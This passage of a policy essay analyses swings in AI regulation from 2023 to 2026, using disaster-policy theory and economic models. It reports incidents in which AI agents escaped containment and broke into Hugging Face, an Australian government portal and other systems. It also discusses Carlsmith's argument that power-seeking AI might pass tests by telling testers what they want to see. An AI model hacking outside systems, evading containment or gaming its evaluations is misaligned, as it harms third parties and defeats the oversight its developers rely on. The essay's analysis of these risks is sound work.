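In 2026, by contrast, the federal government acted before party control changed. The June order, the accord and the October demand for incident reports all came from a Republican president with a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses on 3 November, but the new members take office only in January 2027. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

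The AI industry's campaign groups did badly. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Some of the industry's advertising had not mentioned AI at all. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one such advertisement, which praised a Republican candidate in Texas for supporting technology investment to "defeat China".

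The pro-safety groups' record is less impressive than the big win that *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes. According to Fortune's tally, most Republicans backed by these groups or their opponents lost in the closest races. A Democratic landslide would produce that result whatever the groups thought about AI.

Their most expensive contest had been the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported the rules Leading the Future was fighting. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation".

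It is hard to tell how much AI affected votes in November. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victory partly to anxiety about AI, while Hashim thinks AI decided only some local races and ballot measures. Polls on voters' priorities support Hashim's view. Campaign staff evidently thought the subject was worth spending money on, since technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising. The clearest evidence of an effect comes from local ballot measures, where voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 cases, though they could have done so because of electricity bills or water use without having any opinion on frontier models.

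Both parties were divided. The Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers said "we must slow down development of AI" in the same week that Trump blamed a conspiracy. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much technology law, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary after resisting White House pressure over his AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

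Democrats agreed that AI needed rules but not on which ones. Their proposals ranged from audits, proposed by Lori Trahan, to a ban on superintelligent AI, supported by Abdul El-Sayed, their Senate candidate in Michigan. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the size of the party's victory to deepen these disagreements, because it brought many different kinds of Democrat to Congress.

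They will also need Republican votes. On the highest counts made the day after the election, Democrats would have 56 senators and 261 representatives. That is four senators short of the 60 needed to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

### Which explanation fits which turn

Party control fits the January 2025 swing far better than the other explanations do. Public concern about AI was flat, DeepSeek arrived too late to have caused the swing, and OpenAI changed its position afterwards. Party control explains events elsewhere less directly. The European Commission dropped its liability proposal in February 2025, though no election had changed its leadership. In Britain, a party that had promised a frontier AI bill took power and then delayed it. However, British ministers reportedly wanted to stay in line with Trump,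 so the American election may have had some effect abroad. Party control also doesn't explain the veto of SB 1047, since a Democratic governor rejected a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

ChatGPT, the rise in public concern and the companies' requests for regulation all came within a few months of each other in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. The same party held the White House throughout, and competition with China was already a serious concern, so neither explains the timing. Public opinion and the companies both favored regulation, which may be why the White House could act so quickly. It may also be why the measures were so mild, since the companies had agreed to most of them.

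The return towards rules in 2026 is the hardest swing to explain, because party control had not changed and the Pew figures show no rise in concern by June. Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do before both the testing agreements of May and the June order, which suggests that evidence of hacking ability influenced officials before any agent escaped. From July onwards, the incidents, the companies' appeals and the approaching election all added to the pressure for rules. The administration demanded incident reports on 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications and less than four weeks before an election that the president's party looked likely to lose.

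## Whether an AI incident restores the will to regulate

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The next day Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, asked whether the breach would finally produce AI safety regulation. Political scientists have found that disasters sometimes lead to safety rules, and have identified some of the reasons most disasters change very little.

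### Events, windows and attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland wrote the standard definition of a focusing event in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and that it does harm or reveals "the possibility of future harms" to a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it hard to settle the matter quietly. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention. COVID-19 fits the definition badly because it spread everywhere over many weeks and experts had long expected a pandemic.

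John Kingdon's 1984 theory explains why attention to a problem is not enough to change policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his three "streams", which run separately most of the time. The problem stream is what officials notice and worry about. The policy stream is the stock of proposals that specialists have drafted, and often toned down, until they look workable and affordable. The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure groups and who holds office. A policy window is the short period in which all three come together. Attention can shift in a day but a workable proposal takes years, so somebody usually has to write the proposal before the problem is in the news. Kingdon also thought an event holds attention mainly when it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

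Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public attention to a problem fades. In the passages that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces, experts worry about a problem for some time while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the government can fix the problem. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who benefits from the current arrangement. They get discouraged or bored, and attention drops to a low level, with occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm almost always survive it, so a brief scare that produces an institution can have effects for decades.

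Together, the theories suggest four conditions under which an event is likely to produce a law:

- it has visible victims, so that the harm is more than a statistic;
- someone is clearly to blame, preferably someone other than the officials who have to act;
- a suitable proposal is ready;
- the opponents are weak or divided.

These conditions are loose enough to fit almost any outcome in hindsight. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports the same complaint about studies that use Kingdon's terms. Applying the conditions to disasters that ended differently helps to test them.

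### Thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Sandy Hook

In 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced a bill to lower drug prices and tighten control over drug trials. John Swann, a historian at the FDA, the American drug regulator, recalls that the industry, the American Medical Association and members of his own party opposed the bill, and that the White House did not support it at first. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, but the drug's American distributor had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what counted as trials. The FDA ties the drug to 17 babies born with deformities in the United States.

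According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Kefauver later said he alerted the press in July 1962 because his bill was losing momentum. The Senate passed it 78 to 0 on 23 August, with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another disaster like thalidomide. Both houses approved the final version unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Thalidomide had given senators no new reason to vote for the provision meant to lower drug prices, the subject Kefauver had started with, and a newspaper report, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill*, noted that he lost that provision.

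On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. About 140,000 people left their homes, but little radiation escaped and nobody is known to have died from it. A presidential commission blamed the operators' training, the plant's owner and equipment supplier, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

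Congress had no equivalent of the Kefauver bill ready after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and that November the House rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. Regulation still tightened a great deal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every reactor, so it could hold back new operating licences for almost a year and demand better training, control rooms and emergency plans without waiting for Congress. In December, the plants' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had good reason to take it seriously, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all and the regulator could punish a plant that ignored the institute's advice.

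Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and its operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Few people outside the industry heard about it, and the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania.

On 14 December 2012, a shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut killed 20 children and six adults. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed background checks on buyers at gun shows and online. On 17 April 2013, four months after the shooting, the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour, six short of the 60 votes needed. A textbook chapter, the Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, puts public support for universal checks at over 90 per cent, but adds that interest generally fades within a month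 of a mass shooting. Opponents of the bill were more likely than supporters to choose a candidate on that issue alone.

| | Thalidomide | Three Mile Island | Sandy Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Evacuated families, but no known deaths | Yes |
| Clear blame | Mostly on the manufacturer | Shared among companies and the regulator | On the gunman, with a dispute about gun laws |
| Ready proposal | Yes | No, but the regulator had powers | Yes |
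| Opposition | Collapsed | Accepted reform, resisted a halt | United and large enough to block a vote |
| Federal result | Statute in three months | New rules and an industry body | No statute |

Visible victims were therefore neither enough nor strictly necessary. Opposition mattered more after Sandy Hook, and after Three Mile Island the existing regulator largely made up for the lack of a bill. Three famous disasters can't establish a general rule, but DeLeo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about school shootings. When a subject is bitterly contested, more attention encourages each side to promote its own explanation, and the shooting itself doesn't settle which is right.

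### Warning shots

People who study AI risk call an accident a warning shot if it is alarming but limited enough for society to recover and respond. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the hopeful view that large, visible accidents or credible near misses could change public preferences, liability law and regulatory thresholds enough to make major further steps towards superintelligence politically, legally or commercially impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more tentative, and its open research questions include how a warning shot might lead to useful changes.

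A company can explain away a warning shot. An article on the legal site Lawfare argued that "The apology doubles as an advertisement" because OpenAI had attributed the Hugging Face breach to its models' capability and persistence rather than to negligence or a badly configured test network. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI's makes the breach sound like a discovery rather than something someone should have prevented. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, rejected the idea that nobody could have seen it coming. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) said the breach exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

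*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. This is close to Kingdon's remark about worries in the back of people's minds. If so, the years of statements about loss of control may have been useful preparation, though they produced hardly any binding law. In July 2026 even a commentary in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI*, said that "AI doomers" calling for more oversight "have a point".

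*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a scare may not slow AI developers down. In its model, a laboratory chooses whether to lead the race or follow, and a disaster does it the same harm, D, whoever causes it. If the risk of disaster is also the same whoever leads, a higher D makes both choices worse by the same amount and leaves the decision unchanged. If the laboratory thinks it is safer than its rival, a scare that raises its estimate of D gives it more reason to lead. Suppose it expects a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it leads and 20 per cent if its rival does. Leading then reduces its expected loss by 0.2D − 0.1D = 0.1D, which doubles if an accident convinces the laboratory that D is twice as large.

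The model excludes accidents severe enough to trigger outside liability rules, so it is better read as an argument for regulation than as a prediction that none will come. It also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Sam Altman was in Washington a week after OpenAI's admission, pushing for a quick rollout of the AI model involved. By September he was supporting Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, as one would expect if companies lose too much by slowing down alone.

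A worse accident might come too late to help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a severe pandemic created with an AI model's help. Governments could be too busy caring for the sick to regulate AI, while its development carried on much as before. Investigators might also never establish that AI had played a part. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers probably could not learn enough even from a clear case, because nobody can analyse in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind. After the Hugging Face breach, investigators could use the agents' messages to reconstruct much of what they had done, but engineers would need to know more than that to build agents that would not do the same.

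Accidents can also lead to the wrong rules. The 1962 drug law required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who think the new law would not have kept it off the American market, partly because animal tests could easily have missed the danger. Cato is a free-market institute, and its account puts little emphasis on the law's tighter control of trials, which did address how the tablets had reached pregnant women. Still, Congress used the disaster to pass a good deal of regulation that had little to do with it.

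Governments don't have to wait for an accident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one could do extensive harm. Test results can also persuade people. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Amodei as saying that much stronger regulation would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, he thought there was enough evidence. The evidence about Anthropic's Mythos model won over Representative Lori Trahan, but the administration responded that spring only with voluntary testing.

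### The incidents of 2026 against the four conditions

The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition quite well. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned about it together. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The other incidents fit less well. Australia's government did not hear about the June breach of its Medicare portal until September. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May incident that OpenAI did not report, involving the software package service RubyGems. An incident that becomes public months later, in a list of similar ones, has little of the shock that Birkland describes.

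Repeated incidents may still help by adding to experience of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as such experience accumulates rather than after a single event. In August the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI* (2026) was already citing two unsanctioned actions by agents in British government tests and another incident found by an outside evaluator. Several escapes suggest that the usual ways of containing agents don't work, while a single one could be bad luck.

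The lack of visible victims was the greatest weakness in the case for new rules. The main victim in July was a technology company, and nobody was injured. A senator could describe what might have happened if the agents had attacked a hospital, but had no injured patient to call as a witness. The Medicare breach involved ordinary people more closely but apparently did them little direct harm. In this respect the incidents were more like Davis-Besse than Three Mile Island, though a major difference from Davis-Besse was that the public heard about them.

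Blame was clearer, since OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, and 15 Republican attorneys general held it responsible within two weeks. It was less clear which law, if any, OpenAI had broken. Federal officials also shared some blame, because Trump had ended the reporting requirement for frontier models in January 2025. That gave them an obvious interest in treating the breach as the company's failure rather than a gap in the law.

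Congress had almost too many proposals to choose from. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission, but they had written most of it with other dangers in mind. The act's power to halt a model applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk, which the breach probably was not. The act was also tied to the separate fight over state laws. Senator Warner's bill did not yet have a number when he asked the Senate to pass it. By contrast, Kefauver's bill had been debated for more than a year when thalidomide made the news, and it needed only additions.

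Divisions among the opponents should have helped the supporters of regulation, but those who remained opposed were well placed to stop it. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, after years of resisting several kinds of them, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley wanted compulsory tests. Ted Cruz could still block Warner's request with a single objection, and a president who preferred voluntary commitments could veto any bill. The supporters were also divided over whether they wanted audits, licences, liability or a ban, whereas the supporters of background checks in 2013 had agreed on one text and still lost.

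### Attention, proposals, law and enforcement

The incidents had very different effects on the four things that usually get counted as a "response".

| | By early December 2026 | How far the incidents explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Letters from Congress and state officials within two weeks, then a Senate hearing | Almost entirely |
| Proposals | Warner's safety board, the Sanders–Casar ban, OpenAI's own request for rules | Partly, since several ideas were older |
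| Enacted law | No new federal statute or regulation for frontier developers | No effect yet |
| Enforcement | Subpoenas from Alabama and the FTC, formal questions from the European Commission | Largely, but all under existing laws |

The first response to the breach was attention, which required the least commitment. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. The consumer group Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the breach a "historic inflection point" and demanded an investigation. Branch (2026), also of Public Citizen, wrote in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the breach had shattered the premise that existing safety practices were sufficient. But few voters were choosing a candidate because of AI, so members of Congress risked little by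 sending a letter and doing nothing more.

Enforcement moved much faster than legislation, as it had after Three Mile Island. Alabama's subpoena and the first EU requests for information both went out on 24 August, about five weeks after OpenAI's admission. Officials in both places already had the powers they needed, and the incident gave them a reason to use them. The limits of those powers also mattered. LawAI reports that OpenAI had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach, and suggests that companies may be underreporting partly because it is unclear how far the Act's reporting duty extends.

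By early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face breach, too little time to conclude that the incidents had failed to produce a law. DeLeo and colleagues credit the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989 with breaking a long deadlock in Congress, but the Oil Pollution Act became law only in August 1990. New York and Connecticut tightened their gun laws within four months of the Sandy Hook shooting. In June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a narrower law than the one it had rejected after Sandy Hook. Most state legislatures had no regular session between the breach and December 2026, and the new Congress had not yet met.

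The case for an effect could also weaken with time. Attention may fade as Downs described, or the next incidents may seem routine. If Congress passes a frontier law in 2027, the new Democratic majorities will explain it equally well. The law's contents would help distinguish the incident's influence from that of the new majorities. Most proposals before July 2026 dealt with disclosure, audits and the release of finished models. Binding rules on how a company isolates its own tests, or a duty to warn the victims of an escaped agent, would be much stronger evidence that what happened at Hugging Face influenced the law.

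## What the swings imply for relying on regulation as a brake

A legal brake matters only if companies would otherwise release AI systems they have good reason to doubt. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why they might. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or military strategy. If such a system's goals differed from those its developers intended, it would have a reason to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.

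The argument has six steps, and Carlsmith gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He gave an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build these systems. He next gave a 40 per cent chance that systems that would never seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. In 2021 he put the overall chance of a catastrophe by this route by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

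Carlsmith worries more about a very useful AI system that has passed its tests, perhaps because it worked out what the testers wanted to see, than about one that obviously misbehaves. Nobody would knowingly sell the second kind, because it would be useless. He does not assume that developers are reckless, but a developer that deploys the useful system gets the profit and the lead over its competitors, while most of the possible harm falls on other people. Carlsmith compares this to breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans. If they could design a vaccine during a pandemic, somebody would put them to work, even knowing that they might seize power given the chance. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one takes the risk.

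### What a brake would have to change

Carlsmith points out that drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being first, but that this doesn't mean they race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and liability have raised the "bottom". An AI rule could do the same if it made even the least careful developer prefer waiting to a doubtful release.

Fines may not be enough to stop a company from launching a model early. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion would earn an extra €1 billion by launching now instead of in six months. Its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is €600 million. If it thinks it has an even chance of paying that, the expected cost is €300 million, so it launches. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger deterrent because it ends the earnings, but only if the company expects officials to issue one.

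A brake also has to work when the evidence of risk is unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes such a case. The company's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish.

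If officials had to prove danger, they would have to let a model like that through. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* would put the burden on the developer, which could not release the model until it had shown it could manage the risk. That takes much more political will, since officials would be holding back products nobody had shown to be dangerous.

### The argument from volatility

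The changes of policy since 2023 suggest an argument against counting on such a rule:

1. A brake prevents a dangerous release only if it is in force, and officials use it, at the time.
2. Political will for such rules changes within a few years.
3. A statute takes years to pass and apply.
4. Nobody knows when the dangerous release will come.

If all four are true, binding rules may well not be in place when people need them. That is a reason to plan for their absence, but it doesn't show that passing a law is pointless.

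A brake has to be in force when it is needed, almost by definition, but it doesn't have to be an AI statute. The US Commerce Secretary's order of June 2026 made Anthropic suspend two new models, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Officials can use such a power without years of preparation, but whether they do depends on who holds office. A brake can also help even if it later lapses. In the 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written after he had joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, because researchers can use the time to work on safety.

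American policy changed direction three times in less than four years, moving between a mild reporting duty, no duty and informal demands. Congress never enacted a brake, so a later majority had none to repeal. The record therefore shows how long weak support lasts, but support that followed thousands of deaths might last much longer. Carlsmith calls widespread political will the main bottleneck and thinks it might change dramatically as AI affects more people's lives.

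Most experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. The experts also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of larger models for safety reasons. They answered before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

The time it takes to make a law varies more than the argument implies. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act to enforceable rules for frontier models. China took four months for its 2023 measures on generative AI. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but almost two years after Senator Wiener introduced its vetoed predecessor. Political will mainly has to last until a statute passes, because opponents then need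 votes of their own to repeal or postpone it.

A law passed quickly may not work for some time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed federal framework used single sentences to describe work that would take several years. Several provisions depended on the term "severe risk", which the framework did not define, and experts had no agreed way to test for loss of control. If Congress displaced state laws before the federal system could function, the country could temporarily have neither in force.

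Nobody knows when a dangerous model will be released, but political will to regulate probably rises with the danger. More capable models cause more alarming incidents, and officials respond, as they did in 2026. If this pattern holds, binding rules are more likely to be in force when a dangerous model is released than at an average time.

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a reason not to rely on incidents to prompt regulation. A more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. A year with few incidents could then persuade legislators that the problem was over.

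### How much speed matters

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how sensitive the argument is to timing. If a policy window, the limited period in which a law can pass, stays open for 12 months on average and has the same chance of closing each month (about 8 per cent), its length follows an exponential distribution. The probability that it is still open after t months is then e^(−t/12). That is about 14 per cent (e^−2) for a law that needs 24 months and about 61 per cent (e^−0.5) for one that needs six.

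The table gives the chance, in per cent, of finishing a law before the window closes.

| Average length of window | Law needs 6 months | Law needs 12 months | Law needs 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 61 | 37 | 14 |
| 36 months | 85 | 72 | 51 |

The law must also still be in force when the dangerous release comes, and officials must act in time. Suppose the chance of the first is 80 per cent and, if the law is in force, the chance of the second is 70 per cent. The six-month law then has about a 34 per cent chance of working (0.61 × 0.8 × 0.7), and the 24-month law about 8 per cent.

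Several windows may open before the danger arrives. Even if supporters start from nothing each time, three 12-month windows give the 24-month law about a 35 per cent chance of passing in at least one of them, and the six-month law about a 94 per cent chance.

A constant monthly risk of losing the chance to pass a law describes attention after a scandal reasonably well, but it describes elections poorly because they end that chance on known dates. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 to January 2029. A bill that is ready in the 23rd month can still pass, though the president may veto it, but two months later it would face a different Congress.

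### More than one government

The chances of having a working brake look better if several governments try. Suppose the United States, the European Union and China each have a 40 per cent chance of a working brake at the critical time. If the three are independent, the probability that at least one has a brake is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 per cent. If either all three have a brake or none does, the probability is 40 per cent.

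Governments' willingness to regulate AI probably moves together only in part. One reason for it to move together is the belief, described in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that each month gained in a race for frontier AI does more for national security than the safety that regulation would provide. Once one large country acts on this belief, others have more reason to do the same. British ministers delayed their frontier AI bill partly to stay in line with Washington. But the EU's frontier duties took effect on schedule in 2025, seven months after Trump revoked the American reporting duty.

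Even then, rules in one place may not restrain a developer in another. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but the company can keep selling it elsewhere, and an agent running in California can break into a computer in Lyon. The agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal belonged to an American company. Losing a market as large as Europe would persuade some developers to fix a model, but perhaps not a developer that believed it was about to win the AI race.

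If a dangerous release could come from any of the three, and each government could stop only its own developers, all three would need a brake. The probability that all three have one is 0.4^3, or about 6 per cent, if they are independent, but 40 per cent if they move together. A shared political mood raises the chance that all three have a brake, but lowers the chance that at least one does.

One country's restraint can also encourage another's. In an example from Carlsmith's 2026 essay, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you do better by rushing too. If you expect it to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of winning. On these numbers, both countries could settle on going slowly, provided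 each believed the other would keep to it.

The swings make it harder to believe that an international agreement would hold. Carlsmith mentions that a party might pull out after a change of political leadership. The United States dropped its main rule on frontier models the day a new president took office, so a foreign government would have reason to doubt an American promise that had to last through the next election.

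### What companies do when they expect repeal

Economists have studied a similar problem in utilities such as electricity, water and telephones. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that quite different regulatory procedures could work as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions. Without a credible commitment to such restraint, companies did not make long-term investments.

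Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it can't dig them up and sell them, so a government can force prices down until they barely cover running costs. The company keeps operating because stopping would be worse, and voters get cheap water. Investors who see this coming build too little, spend as little as possible on maintenance and choose projects that pay back quickly. In 1999 Azurix paid almost $440 million to run the water service in much of Buenos Aires province. Azurix said the provincial government broke its promises on prices, and within about two years the company decided to give the service back.

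An AI company worries instead that it may spend money or time obeying a safety rule that the government then repeals, giving an advantage to a competitor that waited. Studies of power plants come closer to this situation. *Waiting for the Courts* (2019) examined American coal plants while judges considered a challenge to a new pollution rule. Plants that were less likely to fall under the rule installed less of the expensive pollution-control equipment and cut their pollution by 13 per cent less on average. Many switched to it after the court upheld the rule. The delay added $124 million to the cost of compliance.

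A government's history of repealing laws can weaken the rules it keeps. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied American states that required electricity suppliers to use renewable energy. Companies built less new renewable capacity in those that had previously passed and repealed a law restructuring the electricity industry.

Doubt about whether a rule will be enforced can occasionally reduce pollution. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, estimated that plant owners at one point saw only a 43 per cent chance that the government would enforce its limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. Settling the question early would have raised the owners' profits by $1.39 billion, but it would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. This result depended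 on many plants being close to shutting down. Where closures were unlikely, settling the question early would have reduced pollution. The leading AI developers are expanding, so they are probably more like the plants that were unlikely to close.

Some safety spending, such as protecting models from theft, remains useful to a company after a rule is repealed. But a company that holds back a model for six months under a rule that Congress then repeals can't recover the lost time. A developer that expects repeal therefore has a reason to do the paperwork, postpone anything costly and lobby. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a similar argument by the researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives companies strong incentives to comply only superficially. A company might also rush to release a model before a rule takes effect, especially if the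 rule gives existing models extra time to comply, as the EU's did.

Weak political will can also undermine companies' own promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, noting that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness. The company had partly been counting on rules that would also bind its competitors.

### Planning around an unreliable brake

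Some people conclude that we should rely on other safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for tax credits and government purchasing that reward safer developers, on the grounds that there is little organised support for mandates and that incentives don't slow anyone down. But this also means incentives can't stop a company that would rather forgo the reward and launch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers insurers, who have a reason to demand precautions because they pay for accidents. But no insurer could fully pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, so insurers have little reason to charge for the worst risks.

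Company policies are easier to change than laws. An Anthropic employee's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company had always been able to revise its policy, although many people saw it as a binding promise. Such policies can still influence law, even if a company later drops the promises in them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

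One researcher's estimates suggest that these substitutes are much weaker than strong government action. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation might give researchers ten years to make advanced AI safe, while the US government acting alone might give them one to three years. A leading company relying only on its own lead would have two to nine months. With even less political will, a small team inside a company would have to work with little support.

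*The current bottleneck is political will* reports Greenblatt's tentative estimate that the risk of AI taking over is about 45 per cent under the small-team plan and 7 per cent under the international one. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, it can make sense to work for a regulatory brake even while expecting not to get one. A one-in-four chance of the international plan, with the small-team plan otherwise, would lower the risk from 45 per cent to about 36 per cent (0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 45).

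Others would prepare for the next window. In the calculation above, doing 18 of the 24 months' work in advance raises the chance of success from 14 to 61 per cent. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build expert institutions, gather information and acquire flexible powers before anyone knows exactly which rules are needed. They argue that this would cost taxpayers money but hardly burden companies, so optimists and pessimists about AI could both support it. However, governments can also neglect or redirect expert institutions, as the Trump administration redirected the American testing centre in 2025.

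Deregulation is legally as reversible as regulation, as its supporters can point out, but restoring a rule does not undo what happened while it was gone. American officials tried to restore a rule when they demanded incident reports in October 2026. Even when a government succeeds, it can't recall model weights that a company has already published, or learn in time about a training run that nobody reported. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises the belief that governments should win the race first and tidy up afterwards, which depends on deregulation being reversible.

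Needless delay also does irreversible harm. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people who die while waiting for safe superintelligence might have lived much longer with its help. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delays of a few years would easily meet that threshold, though delays of decades might not. Regulation that governments kept tightening and loosening for political reasons would do worse, because it would delay companies without giving researchers a steady period to work in.

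At best, the swings are governments correcting mistakes. Winter and Bullock argue that a government may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if it acts too early, but may lose its chance to act if it waits too long. Under that much uncertainty, a policy that never changed would be suspicious. But a correction should follow new evidence. The partial return to oversight in 2026 meets that standard fairly well, since officials were reacting to demonstrated model capabilities. The revocation of January 2025 does not, because Trump had promised it 13 months earlier and no discovery in between had made frontier models look safer.

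## How AI rules could be built to outlast a change of politics

The table lists the main AI measures that governments and companies adopted from 2023 onwards, and what had happened to each by early December 2026.

| Measure | Made | Legal form | What happened | By what act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary commitment | No official ever checked compliance | None |
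| China's measures on generative AI | July 2023 | Agency rule | Still in force | None |
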